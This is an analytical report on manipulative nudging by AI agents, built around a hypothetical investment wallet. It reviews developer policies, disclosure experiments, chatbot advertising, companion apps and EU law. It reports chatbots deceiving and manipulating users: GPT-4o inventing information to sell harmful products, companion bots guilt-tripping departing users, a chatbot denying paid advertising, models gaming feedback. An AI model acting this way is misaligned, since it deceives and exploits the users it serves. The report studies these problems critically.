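OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes manipulation among its red lines. It prohibits anyone from using the models, in any product, for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy, but does not define manipulation in that passage. A separate principle covers the model's own conduct, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises as "avoiding steering users with an agenda". In September 2025 OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives". In October it added a rule, which deployers cannot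 override, against language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers and with questions based on false premises.

The principle about agendas applies poorly to the wallet's assistant, which would be steering people for the company that deployed it. The principle addresses a model that tries to steer people for its own purposes.

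Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to a definition. Under it, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may persuade with evidence and argument, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It is also dishonest, under the constitution, for Claude to use true statements to create a false impression on purpose. That would rule out the reply about the fund if the assistant left out the card debt in order to mislead.

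The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a warning level for models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm on a large scale. The company uses such levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. An assistant that persuaded a thousand customers to invest in a poor fund would probably fall well short of that warning level, so the framework gives little guidance on how an assistant should treat one customer.

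### When the deployer's interests differ from the user's

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules first, then the deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls deployers "developers"), then the user's. If the wallet company and a user want different things, the model should follow the company unless that would break one of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the deployer's instructions and that users and deployers may have different goals.

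OpenAI promises more for ChatGPT than it requires of businesses that rent its models. For ChatGPT, it commits to openness about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes answers that serve the user rather than revenue. OpenAI encourages those businesses to follow the same principles on openness but doesn't require them to. A customer could therefore get a lower standard from a bank's assistant than from ChatGPT, even when both are built on the same model.

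OpenAI defends the "broad latitude" it gives deployers by trusting that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. This is plausible for restrictions, because users notice when an assistant refuses to help, but much less plausible for hidden steering. Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' study thought the manipulative assistants were helpful, so they would have had no reason to switch to a competitor.

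Deployers may customise the assistant but may not have it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, which describes the February 2025 version. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that a company that intentionally deceives risks penalties on its account. The wallet company could therefore offer an assistant that introduces itself as a guide to the company's own funds, but not one that poses as an independent money coach and recommends the same funds.

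Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does and adapt it to their products, but not use it against the people it is talking to. They may not, for example, have Claude create false urgency with an invented deadline, make threats or exploit users' emotions.

An instruction to discuss only the company's own funds is harder to classify. Shops give their staff similar instructions, and customers expect this. But the user with the card debt would be about €34 worse off after a year because the assistant could not mention a better use for their money. A sensible rule would let a deployer limit which products the assistant offers, but not stop it from warning a user that none of them is a good idea. The company would lose some sales, mostly to users for whom the products were a bad choice.

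Well-meant nudging raises the opposite problem. Suppose the company tells its assistant to steer everyone with expensive debt away from investing. OpenAI wants to avoid paternalism, so it prefers defaults that users can easily override. This suggests that the assistant should explain the case for paying off the card, then help with the fund if the user still wants it. Anthropic's disclosure test leads to a similar result, since the assistant could comfortably explain why it had mentioned the card first.

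Framing is a less clear case. The assistant could tell the user that the debt will cost them €44 or that paying it off will save them €44. Both are true, but the first may work better because people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. A strict ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses might forbid the assistant from choosing it for that reason, even though the user would benefit. Sunstein would probably allow it, as would Nallur and colleagues if the user had agreed to nudging. The simplest solution is to ask the user. Some would happily tell an assistant to be blunt about debt, and their instruction is a better basis for pressure than the company's guess about what is good for them.

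### Testing whether models comply

OpenAI states that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) measured this kind of gap from outside by auditing 16 models against their developers' published rules. Its software picks out individual statements about behaviour, writes prompts to test each one, and has AI models judge the answers. The audit found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges include the developers' own models, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by that developer's evaluator. This is a minimal test, since both models may miss the same problems.

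*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own test suite in March 2026. The *Model Spec* covers topics from dangerous requests to writing style, so a model could score well overall but poorly on manipulation. A bank choosing a model for its assistant would need separate results for the manipulation rule, from tests run with a deployer's sales instructions in place.

The persuasion experiments informally test whether models follow rules against manipulation, and the models did not do well. GPT-4o followed Sabour and colleagues' instructions to steer people towards harmful products. When the instructions included a list of techniques, it used made-up information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models might refuse such instructions.

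Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, partly because these models were good at finding openings for the hidden arguments. They did this months after Anthropic published its constitution. It is debatable whether this use broke the rules, because a short argument about basic income doesn't obviously harm anyone or exploit a weakness. But users did not know that the chatbot had instructions to oppose them, which is hard to reconcile with the test about disclosure.

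The wallet company could run a more direct test before launch. It could create several hundred imaginary users with spare cash and expensive card debt, and have each ask about the fund twice, once under the company's real instructions and once under an instruction to serve only the user. If the assistant mentioned the debt in 20% of conversations under the company's instructions and 95% under the other, the difference would show that the company's instructions were leading the assistant to omit relevant facts. A reviewer could reach that conclusion without deciding whether any single reply was manipulative.

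## Disclosure, consent and the power to refuse

Wallet users can't run that comparison, because they only use the assistant under the company's real instructions. Instead, the guidelines mostly protect users by having the company tell them about the nudging, ask for their consent and let them refuse.

### Four things to disclose

A company that promises to be open about its nudges could mean any of four things.

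| What the company discloses | Example from the wallet | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The system nudges | "This app uses AI to encourage saving" on the opening screen | Decide whether to install the app |
| This message is a nudge | A mark beside the suggested €50 a month | Pause before accepting |
| The method | "People tend to stay close to the first figure they see" | Choose an amount before looking at the suggestion |
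| Whose interest it serves | "We earn €4 if you choose this fund" | Discount the advice or look elsewhere |

The guidelines rarely specify which kinds of disclosure they require. Nallur and colleagues, for example, include no rule that a company must reveal who profits from a nudge. IEEE's guide comes closer with its data log for users. A company could satisfy a loosely worded rule with one sentence on the opening screen, which would be little help to someone choosing between two funds six months later.

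In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens drew a related distinction between openness about a type of nudge and openness about each instance, or token. Suppose a government announces that it will fight obesity by inserting subliminal images of people happily eating carrots into television programmes. It has been open about the type of nudge, but no viewer could notice any particular image. By contrast, a customer in a cafeteria that puts healthy food first can see the arrangement while choosing lunch.

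For Bovens, it is enough that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and object if the government oversteps its mandate. This protects people who never voted for nudging. He doesn't ask a cafeteria, for example, to put up a sign explaining its nudges, because nudges "work best in the dark" and a sign might weaken them.

An adaptive wallet may fail this test even though nothing on the screen is hidden. Everyone in a cafeteria queue can see the whole counter, but a wallet user looking at a list of funds can't tell that the agent moved one to the top for them, or that a neighbour's list has a different order. They would need another user's screen or the company's records to find out. To pass Bovens's test, the company would have to supply this information with each message.

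### Whether disclosed nudges still work

Bovens's remark about the dark was a conjecture that researchers have since tested. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. Some forms came with answers already ticked in favour of comfort, and others in favour of prolonging life. The researchers told people about the defaults either before or after they filled in the form and then let them revise their answers, but the defaults still had an effect.

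The wording of the disclosure makes this result more striking. The disclosure told people that the researchers had assigned others to the opposite default, according to Hagmann (2014), a team member who presented the design in a talk. The ticked boxes therefore carried no medical recommendation, and people had been told so. However, the answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, lists many studies in which disclosure made no significant difference to what people chose. In one of them, a 2018 experiment with real money, Bruns and colleagues nudged people to give away €8 of a €10 fee. Zimmermann and Renaud's finding about visible security nudges is consistent with these results. There are a few exceptions, including an experiment on charitable giving in which disclosure cut the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to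 50%.

In a newer meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones. But the advantage disappeared when they used only studies that also had a group without any nudge, which left them with far fewer results. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. This is decent evidence that a company can label a pre-ticked box without making it useless, but it provides very little evidence about an agent that changes its messages every week.

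Michaelsen also doubts that participants who were told about the nudge knew much more than those who weren't. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and a notice pointing it out raised this only to almost 60%. Many participants also came from online panels where researchers approve their work and pay, and the nudge often asked them to do the researcher a favour. Disclosing the nudge may therefore have made it seem more like an instruction from an employer.

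### What an unchanged effect would mean

Suppose the wallet's suggested €50 a month works equally well with and without a label. The company then has no good excuse for secrecy, since it loses nothing by being open, but the label also hasn't helped anybody resist the suggestion.

Whether that matters depends on why people still go along with the suggestion. Some won't have read the label, and others will have read it and welcomed the suggestion. A third group may have wanted to save less, understood the label and accepted €50 anyway. Disclosure has failed this last group, but the average effect can't show how large the group is. The company could get some idea by giving users a blank field a week later and asking what amount they would choose now.

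Labelling a nudge can respect people's dignity, in Sunstein's sense, even if the label changes no one's behaviour. It also gives people grounds for complaint, since a user who sees that the company earned €4 on a recommendation can take this to a consumer group. These are good reasons to require disclosure, but they don't mean that it protects people from influence. A guideline that relies on a label to protect people from unwanted nudges should require evidence that the label does so.

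### Labels on AI messages

The simplest label states that AI wrote the message. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people policy messages that were labelled as written by AI or by a human, or were unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion.

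Other studies have found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI than when they were labelled as human. Part of the disagreement between studies may come from what researchers measure, since people can rate a message as unconvincing and still shift their views towards it. The survey also reports that the penalty was minimal when AI messages matched the reader's personality, so a label may do little to offset tailoring.

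The most useful experiment for nudging agents compares two kinds of disclosure in live conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

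| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no measurable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably gave people no new information, because 98 to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. EU law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but in a case like this users already know.

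Revealing the chatbot's purpose cut its influence roughly in half, but the rest remained even though people had read what the chatbot was about to do to them. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered most, and the order to hide the goal may have been especially off-putting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people might get used to such notices, and that a deployer could describe its purpose dishonestly.

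These results are consistent with the research on defaults. Someone who sees a ticked box can often guess that somebody wants it ticked, so a disclosure adds little. The purpose of a friendly conversation full of facts is harder to guess. Nallur and colleagues' view that transparency has little downside for the nudger may therefore hold for the wallet's savings screen but not for its chat assistant.

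A general warning doesn't seem to work as well as a specific one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the system, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them, and people still felt just as understood by it. Some of the difference may be because these warnings described a tendency, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card told people exactly what the chatbot would argue.

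Companies have a reason to avoid the kind of disclosure that works. People who learned the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Even admitting to using AI can reduce trust in the person or organisation that discloses it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Schilke and Reimann that found this effect across 13 experiments, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. A wallet company that is honest could lose customers to a rival that stays silent, so a voluntary guideline is least likely to secure the disclosures that would help most.

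However, less influence can leave the user worse off. If a notice about commission makes people ignore the wallet's overdraft warnings too, they will pay more fees. The company should attach the notice to the suggestions it profits from and keep the warnings separate.

### Advertisements inside answers

When somebody pays for a recommendation, the user needs to know whose interest it serves. By late 2024, Microsoft was showing advertisements in its Copilot chatbot, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*.

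Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. It identified the topic of each conversation, profiled the user from what they typed, and picked a relevant product to mention. The researchers told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Depending on the version, its answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements disclosed by a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

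Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant saw the names of two online course providers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it.

When the chatbot used the stronger of two language models, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings, and participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive after learning about the advertisements. Each version had only about 30 users, so the ratings are imprecise. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was remotely relevant. If a company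 advertised less often, its advertisements would probably be harder to detect.

Participants were more likely to ask the chatbot about the advertisements than to click the link. About 18 raised the subject, and many asked the chatbot to leave the products out. The stronger model usually did so, but the weaker one struggled. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise. It said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied.

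The wallet's assistant should therefore handle disclosure and refusal within the conversation. If a user asks whether the company earns anything from a fund, the assistant should give the amount. If they type "stop suggesting funds", that should turn the suggestions off just as a switch in the settings would. Neither rule would help a user who never thinks to ask, so the assistant also has to state the commission in the sentence that recommends the fund, where it is harder to miss than in a corner of the screen.

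### What one agreement covers

Consent can make a nudge much less objectionable. Bovens writes that people have little to complain about if they choose to enter a situation full of nudges, or pick a partner who arranges the fridge to encourage healthy eating. But a partner who later hides the car keys to encourage walking has gone beyond that agreement, even if the aim is still good health.

The wallet's user agrees to a type of nudging, and the agent then chooses each instance. The user might tap "yes" to "personalised savings tips" in January. By June, the agent may have learned to send warnings about job losses on Sunday nights. A company lawyer could argue that these are still personalised savings tips because the terms haven't changed, but the user could fairly reply that they had agreed to something else.

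Asking people for consent again after every change an agent learns isn't practical. An agent that updates every night could generate 365 requests a year, and people would soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to set limits in the original agreement and ask again only when the company wants to cross one.

The company should ask for consent again when it changes what it rewards the agent for, because the same data and messages can then serve a different purpose. It should also ask again when it uses a new kind of data, moves from notifications to conversation, introduces products that are hard to reverse, or adds a new commission. The company could limit these changes to a few times a year, so that the requests would be rare enough for people to read. A change in the agent's habits is harder to define. One workable rule would let the agent vary the hour and wording of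 its messages within stated limits, such as no sales messages after 9 p.m. and none about illness or unemployment, and require consent to go beyond them.

Consent should also expire, perhaps after a year, since a user may have forgotten giving it. The company should then ask again, and stop the nudging if the user doesn't answer, because treating silence as consent would itself nudge the user by making consent the default.

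The agent must have no part in designing the request for consent. It can predict when each user is most likely to agree and which words will persuade them, so an agent rewarded for activity would learn to get consent as efficiently as it gets deposits. Every user should see the same plain screen, with "yes" and "no" equally prominent, at a time the agent didn't choose. Even then, a year of nudging may have changed what the user wants, so a renewal is weaker evidence of free agreement than the first consent was.

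### Refusing more than once

A user can refuse a nudge without recognising it, for example by ignoring every notification from the wallet. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that transparency and resistibility are separate protections. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that people will resist a nudge. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the chatbot's instructions and still moved 6.3 points towards its position.

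Nallur and colleagues' rule that people can sidestep a nudge without effort covers only one nudge at a time, and an agent can try again. Suppose the wallet invites a user every week to lock money into a ten-year fund. The user doesn't want to, but each time there is a 3% chance that they will accept because they are tired or distracted. If the weeks are independent, the chance that they accept within a year is 1 − 0.97⁵², or about 79%. Every invitation complies with the rule, because refusing takes one tap. If the wallet sent an invitation every three months instead, the chance would be about 11%.

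A refusal also lasts only until the next invitation, while an acceptance lasts ten years. Nallur and colleagues don't say how long a refusal should count. A guideline could require a refusal to stand for at least 90 days, and a second refusal to be final unless the user raises the subject. The company would have to apply this rule to the product as a whole, because otherwise an agent that learned from the refusal could offer the same fund the next day with a new message.

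For reversible choices, this would be too strict. A user who dismisses a reminder to pay a bill may want another one tomorrow.

### Pressure not to leave

In a conversation, the number of taps is also a poor measure of how hard it is to refuse, because refusing can feel rude. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when people say goodbye to companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

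The researchers first examined real conversations from two chatbot services and an earlier study. People said goodbye in 11% to 23% of them, and those who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye. A goodbye is therefore a sign that an engaged user is about to leave, which is useful to a company that earns money from the time people spend on its app.

For the next study, the researchers had a language model chat with six popular apps and then sent each app 200 farewells, such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, that the chatbot would suffer without them, or that they weren't allowed to go. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public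 benefit corporation, produced none, which shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave. The audit can't show whether anyone at the other companies designed the replies or the chatbots picked them up from fiction, user-written characters or training for engagement.

The researchers then tested the tactics in an experiment where 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot simply said goodbye back, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Guilt and mock physical restraint had smaller effects, but all five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did.

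Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. 43% of people replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot.

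These delays lasted a minute or two, among paid participants who had just started using the chatbot. The comparison also slightly overstates the effect of manipulation, because the plain goodbye closed the conversation while the other replies left it open. A harmless question might have kept some people there too. Still, everyone could end the conversation by pressing a prominent button, so a reviewer who checked only how easy the interface made it to leave would have passed all six versions.

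Customers may not punish the most effective tactic either. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and gave their opinion of a fictional company. Replies that used guilt or restraint made them more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective, seemed more manipulative to them than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit or warn others.

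The wallet's assistant could use the same trick when a user turns down a fund or closes the chat, by mentioning "one thing about your savings you should know". A better rule would treat a refusal or a goodbye as the end of the sale. The assistant could confirm the user's choice in one sentence, without a question or a new offer. An exception for urgent facts, such as a rent payment due tomorrow that the account can't cover, would be sensible if the company listed those facts in advance. If the agent could decide what counted as urgent, it would soon apply the exception too broadly.

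### A disclosure, a consent term and an off switch for the wallet

The wallet company could put these rules into three short texts. The first would appear beside any fund that the agent recommends:

> An AI chose this suggestion for you and sent it now because you often respond on Friday evenings. We reward the AI for sales of this fund, and we earn €4 if you buy it. You can tap to see the other funds in order of cost.

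This covers all four kinds of disclosure and would meet Nallur and colleagues' transparency requirement. It avoids claiming to know why Friday evenings work. But a user may stop reading it after the tenth message, and it depends on the company telling the truth about the reward. It also can't reveal what the agent left out. If the assistant never mentions the user's credit card debt, the company has no sentence to label.

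The consent term would have its own screen, separate from the general terms:

> For the next 12 months, the wallet's AI may use my payments and my responses to suggest ways to save. It may use signs of money trouble only to hold suggestions back. It may not offer loans, lock my money away for more than a year or send offers after 9 p.m. The company must ask me again before it changes the AI's goal, uses new kinds of data, offers new kinds of product or starts earning a new commission. If I don't answer, the suggestions stop.

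A user who agreed to this would know the main limits and could withdraw using the switch below, but couldn't foresee which tactics the agent would learn within those limits. The term also binds only the person who taps "yes", although a partner who shares the account may feel the effects. Someone short of money may also agree to almost anything that promises help.

The off switch would appear on every suggestion and work by typing "stop" in the chat:

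> AI suggestions are off until you turn them on again. Funds now appear in order of cost, and the AI no longer uses what it learned about you. Your payments, savings and overdraft warnings work as before.

This meets the rule that refusal should carry no penalty, since users keep their overdraft warnings without having to accept sales messages. But sorting funds by cost still steers people, though in a direction most of them would probably choose. The company may also have trained a shared model on the person's responses, and switching off suggestions would not remove their influence from it. People who tend to stick with defaults are the easiest for the agent to nudge and the least likely to use the switch.

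The chat assistant is the hardest part to switch off. A user who has turned off suggestions may still ask it where to put €200. The company could instruct it to serve only the user and to compare the options by cost and risk, but it would still have to present them in some order and frame them in some way.

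## What the law forbids and who answers for harm

The wallet company can ignore all three texts, because the guidelines behind them carry no penalties. The law covers less but is backed by fines. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

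### Two bans in the AI Act

Two bans in the Act matter for nudging agents. The manipulation ban, in Article 5(1)(a), concerns the technique a system uses. The exploitation ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

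The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the bans but are not binding. Each ban applies only to a system that meets all of its conditions, as *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also makes clear.

The manipulation ban applies only to systems that use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The Commission also applies it to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, so the wallet company isn't excused just because nobody there thought of the midnight offers. The Commission's examples include a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data and one that learned to game human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did. Manipulation that is "merely incidental"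 falls outside the ban, provided the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Most of the checklists, by contrast, miss nudges that nobody designed.

The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Minor influence and lawful persuasion don't count. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, but the Commission lets them consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for agents that send everyone something different, because the average-member test would suit them poorly.

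There must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. An authority can act before anyone is hurt if harm is reasonably likely. The authority should also ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company is not responsible for outside events that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression after a private misfortune. The wallet company could try this defence for the gambling losses, but it would be weak because the agent's data included the betting payments.

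Finally, the harm must be significant. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how many victims there are and how vulnerable they are, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant. It reads the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

*Recital 29* in the Act's preamble, which explains both bans, states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The recital has not changed since its adoption, although the EU amended the Act in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with data protection law and the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it complies with the bans.

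### What counts as subliminal

The Commission's original proposal banned only "subliminal techniques" and did not define them. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) sets out the resulting dispute. In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that affects people's behaviour without their knowing they perceived it. The Commission's early example was an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver driving longer than is safe.

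On this narrow reading, the ban would have applied to almost nothing. Bermúdez and colleagues report that the effects of such stimuli, if they exist, disappear after about a tenth of a second and seem to prompt only actions that a person already intended. The same flash of text may also be visible to one viewer and invisible to another, or to the same viewer when tired. And the narrow reading leaves out most of the influence that worries critics. Uber, for instance, showed drivers who were about to log off a message they could easily read, telling them they were $6 short of $40 in earnings.

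Bermúdez and colleagues therefore favour a broader reading, which includes cases where people see the message but don't know how it influences them or can't resist its influence. Industry groups feared that a broad definition would make compliance expensive and discourage useful products. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, accept part of this objection and want a definition that excludes harmless influence.

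Lawmakers avoided much of the problem by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the final text. The meaning of "subliminal" still matters, though, because the word "purposefully" does not qualify it. A company could argue that its agent's manipulation was incidental, but that defence would not cover a subliminal technique. The Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading. They cover influence whose workings the person is unaware of, and their examples include misdirection, which is drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another. The user who got a midnight offer saw the message but could not see that a gambling loss had triggered it, so on this reading the technique could be subliminal. However, most people are also unaware of how an ordinary default affects them. If the broad reading is right, the requirement of significant harm is almost the only thing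 that separates an ordinary default from a prohibited technique.

### Three wallets under the test

Suppose the company sells three versions of the wallet in the EU. In the first, the agent preselects an amount to save each month. In the second, it prompts users several times a day to buy or sell shares. In the third, it has learned to offer a ten-year investment within an hour or two of a gambling loss.

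| Condition | Savings default | Persistent prompts to trade | Prompts timed to distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably not manipulative, as the amount is visible and easy to change | Possibly manipulative, if the agent relies on wearing people down | Manipulative, because it exploits a moment of weakness |
| Material distortion | Unlikely | Depends on the combined effect of the prompts | Likely |
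| Causal link | Easy to test against a blank field | Hard to separate from users' own interest in trading | Plausible, because the offer follows the loss |
| Significant harm | A few euros in overdraft fees | Anything from small fees to lost savings | Serious if the user locks away money they need |
| Likely result | Allowed | Banned only in bad cases | Banned if the sums are large |

The default stays legal even if it hurts many people slightly. If 200,000 of a million users each lost €5 in overdraft fees, the total would be €1 million. The Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but no individual loss would be significant, except perhaps for someone already destitute.

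The trading prompts are the hardest to classify. If they led a user to make four extra trades a week at €1 each, the fees would come to €208 a year, which is probably too little harm to give most people a case. A user who lost €6,000 of savings could show harm much more easily, but causation would be harder to prove because the company would blame the market. An authority would have to show that the user would not have made those trades without the prompts.

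For the third wallet, suppose a user loses €600 on a betting site, gets an offer at 12:40 a.m., locks €4,000 into the fund and then can't pay the rent. The Commission gives a comparable example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise dangerously. The ban applies to that chatbot if its provider took no suitable precautions, even if nobody intended the result. The wallet's offer looks similar, but if the user had put in €20, the same message, sent for the same reason, would probably be legal under the AI Act.

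Under the exploitation ban, heavy debt could count as a specific economic situation, but a single gambling loss doesn't clearly fit any of the ban's categories, and grief and exhaustion fit even less well. The manipulation ban therefore has to cover most of the temporary vulnerabilities that a nudging agent can detect.

### Consumer law and the Digital Services Act

EU consumer law applies even when the harm isn't significant. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. It covers nearly all businesses that deal with consumers in the EU, including those based elsewhere. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2024 that this average consumer may have cognitive biases.

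The directive also bans persistent and unwanted sales approaches by phone, email or other remote media, which arguably include the wallet's notifications. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The chat assistant that praised a fund without mentioning the user's credit card debt might therefore break the rules, although a court could decide that a seller has no duty to point out a better use for the money.

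The rule most relevant to the midnight offer covers traders who exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, but only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. The agent had detected the gambling loss, but no employee knew about it, so a court would have to decide whether the company was aware of it. If the court decided it was not, companies would have a reason to avoid finding out what their agents respond to.

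Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. A wallet that sells funds directly to its users is probably not a platform, so the article would not apply to it. The article also excludes practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers.

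### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would close this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in all 27 member states. It is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

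Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that one of them is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. A wallet that kept offering a fund after the user had refused it could break this rule even if every offer had a large "no" button. The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without a new law. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread cross-border infringements.

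The proposal is milder on addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislative texts in this proposal and in another to protect children. Article 17 covers features such as engagement streaks and some interactions with AI, and mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but decided against it, partly because this could disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners and worries that companies will use them as a defence against charges of manipulation.

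An off switch does little against an agent that has learned how to keep people from using it. But the proposal also bans conduct that undermines the new digital rules, including through interface design, according to the table of provisions in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A wallet that persuaded users not to switch off their savings streaks might break this rule.

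Commentators disagree about how well the proposal deals with temporary vulnerability. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. Under the proposed test, a misfortune must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, which might exclude ordinary tiredness or a bad week. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog identifies another gap, which is that the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on such advertising covers only minors and sensitive categories of data.

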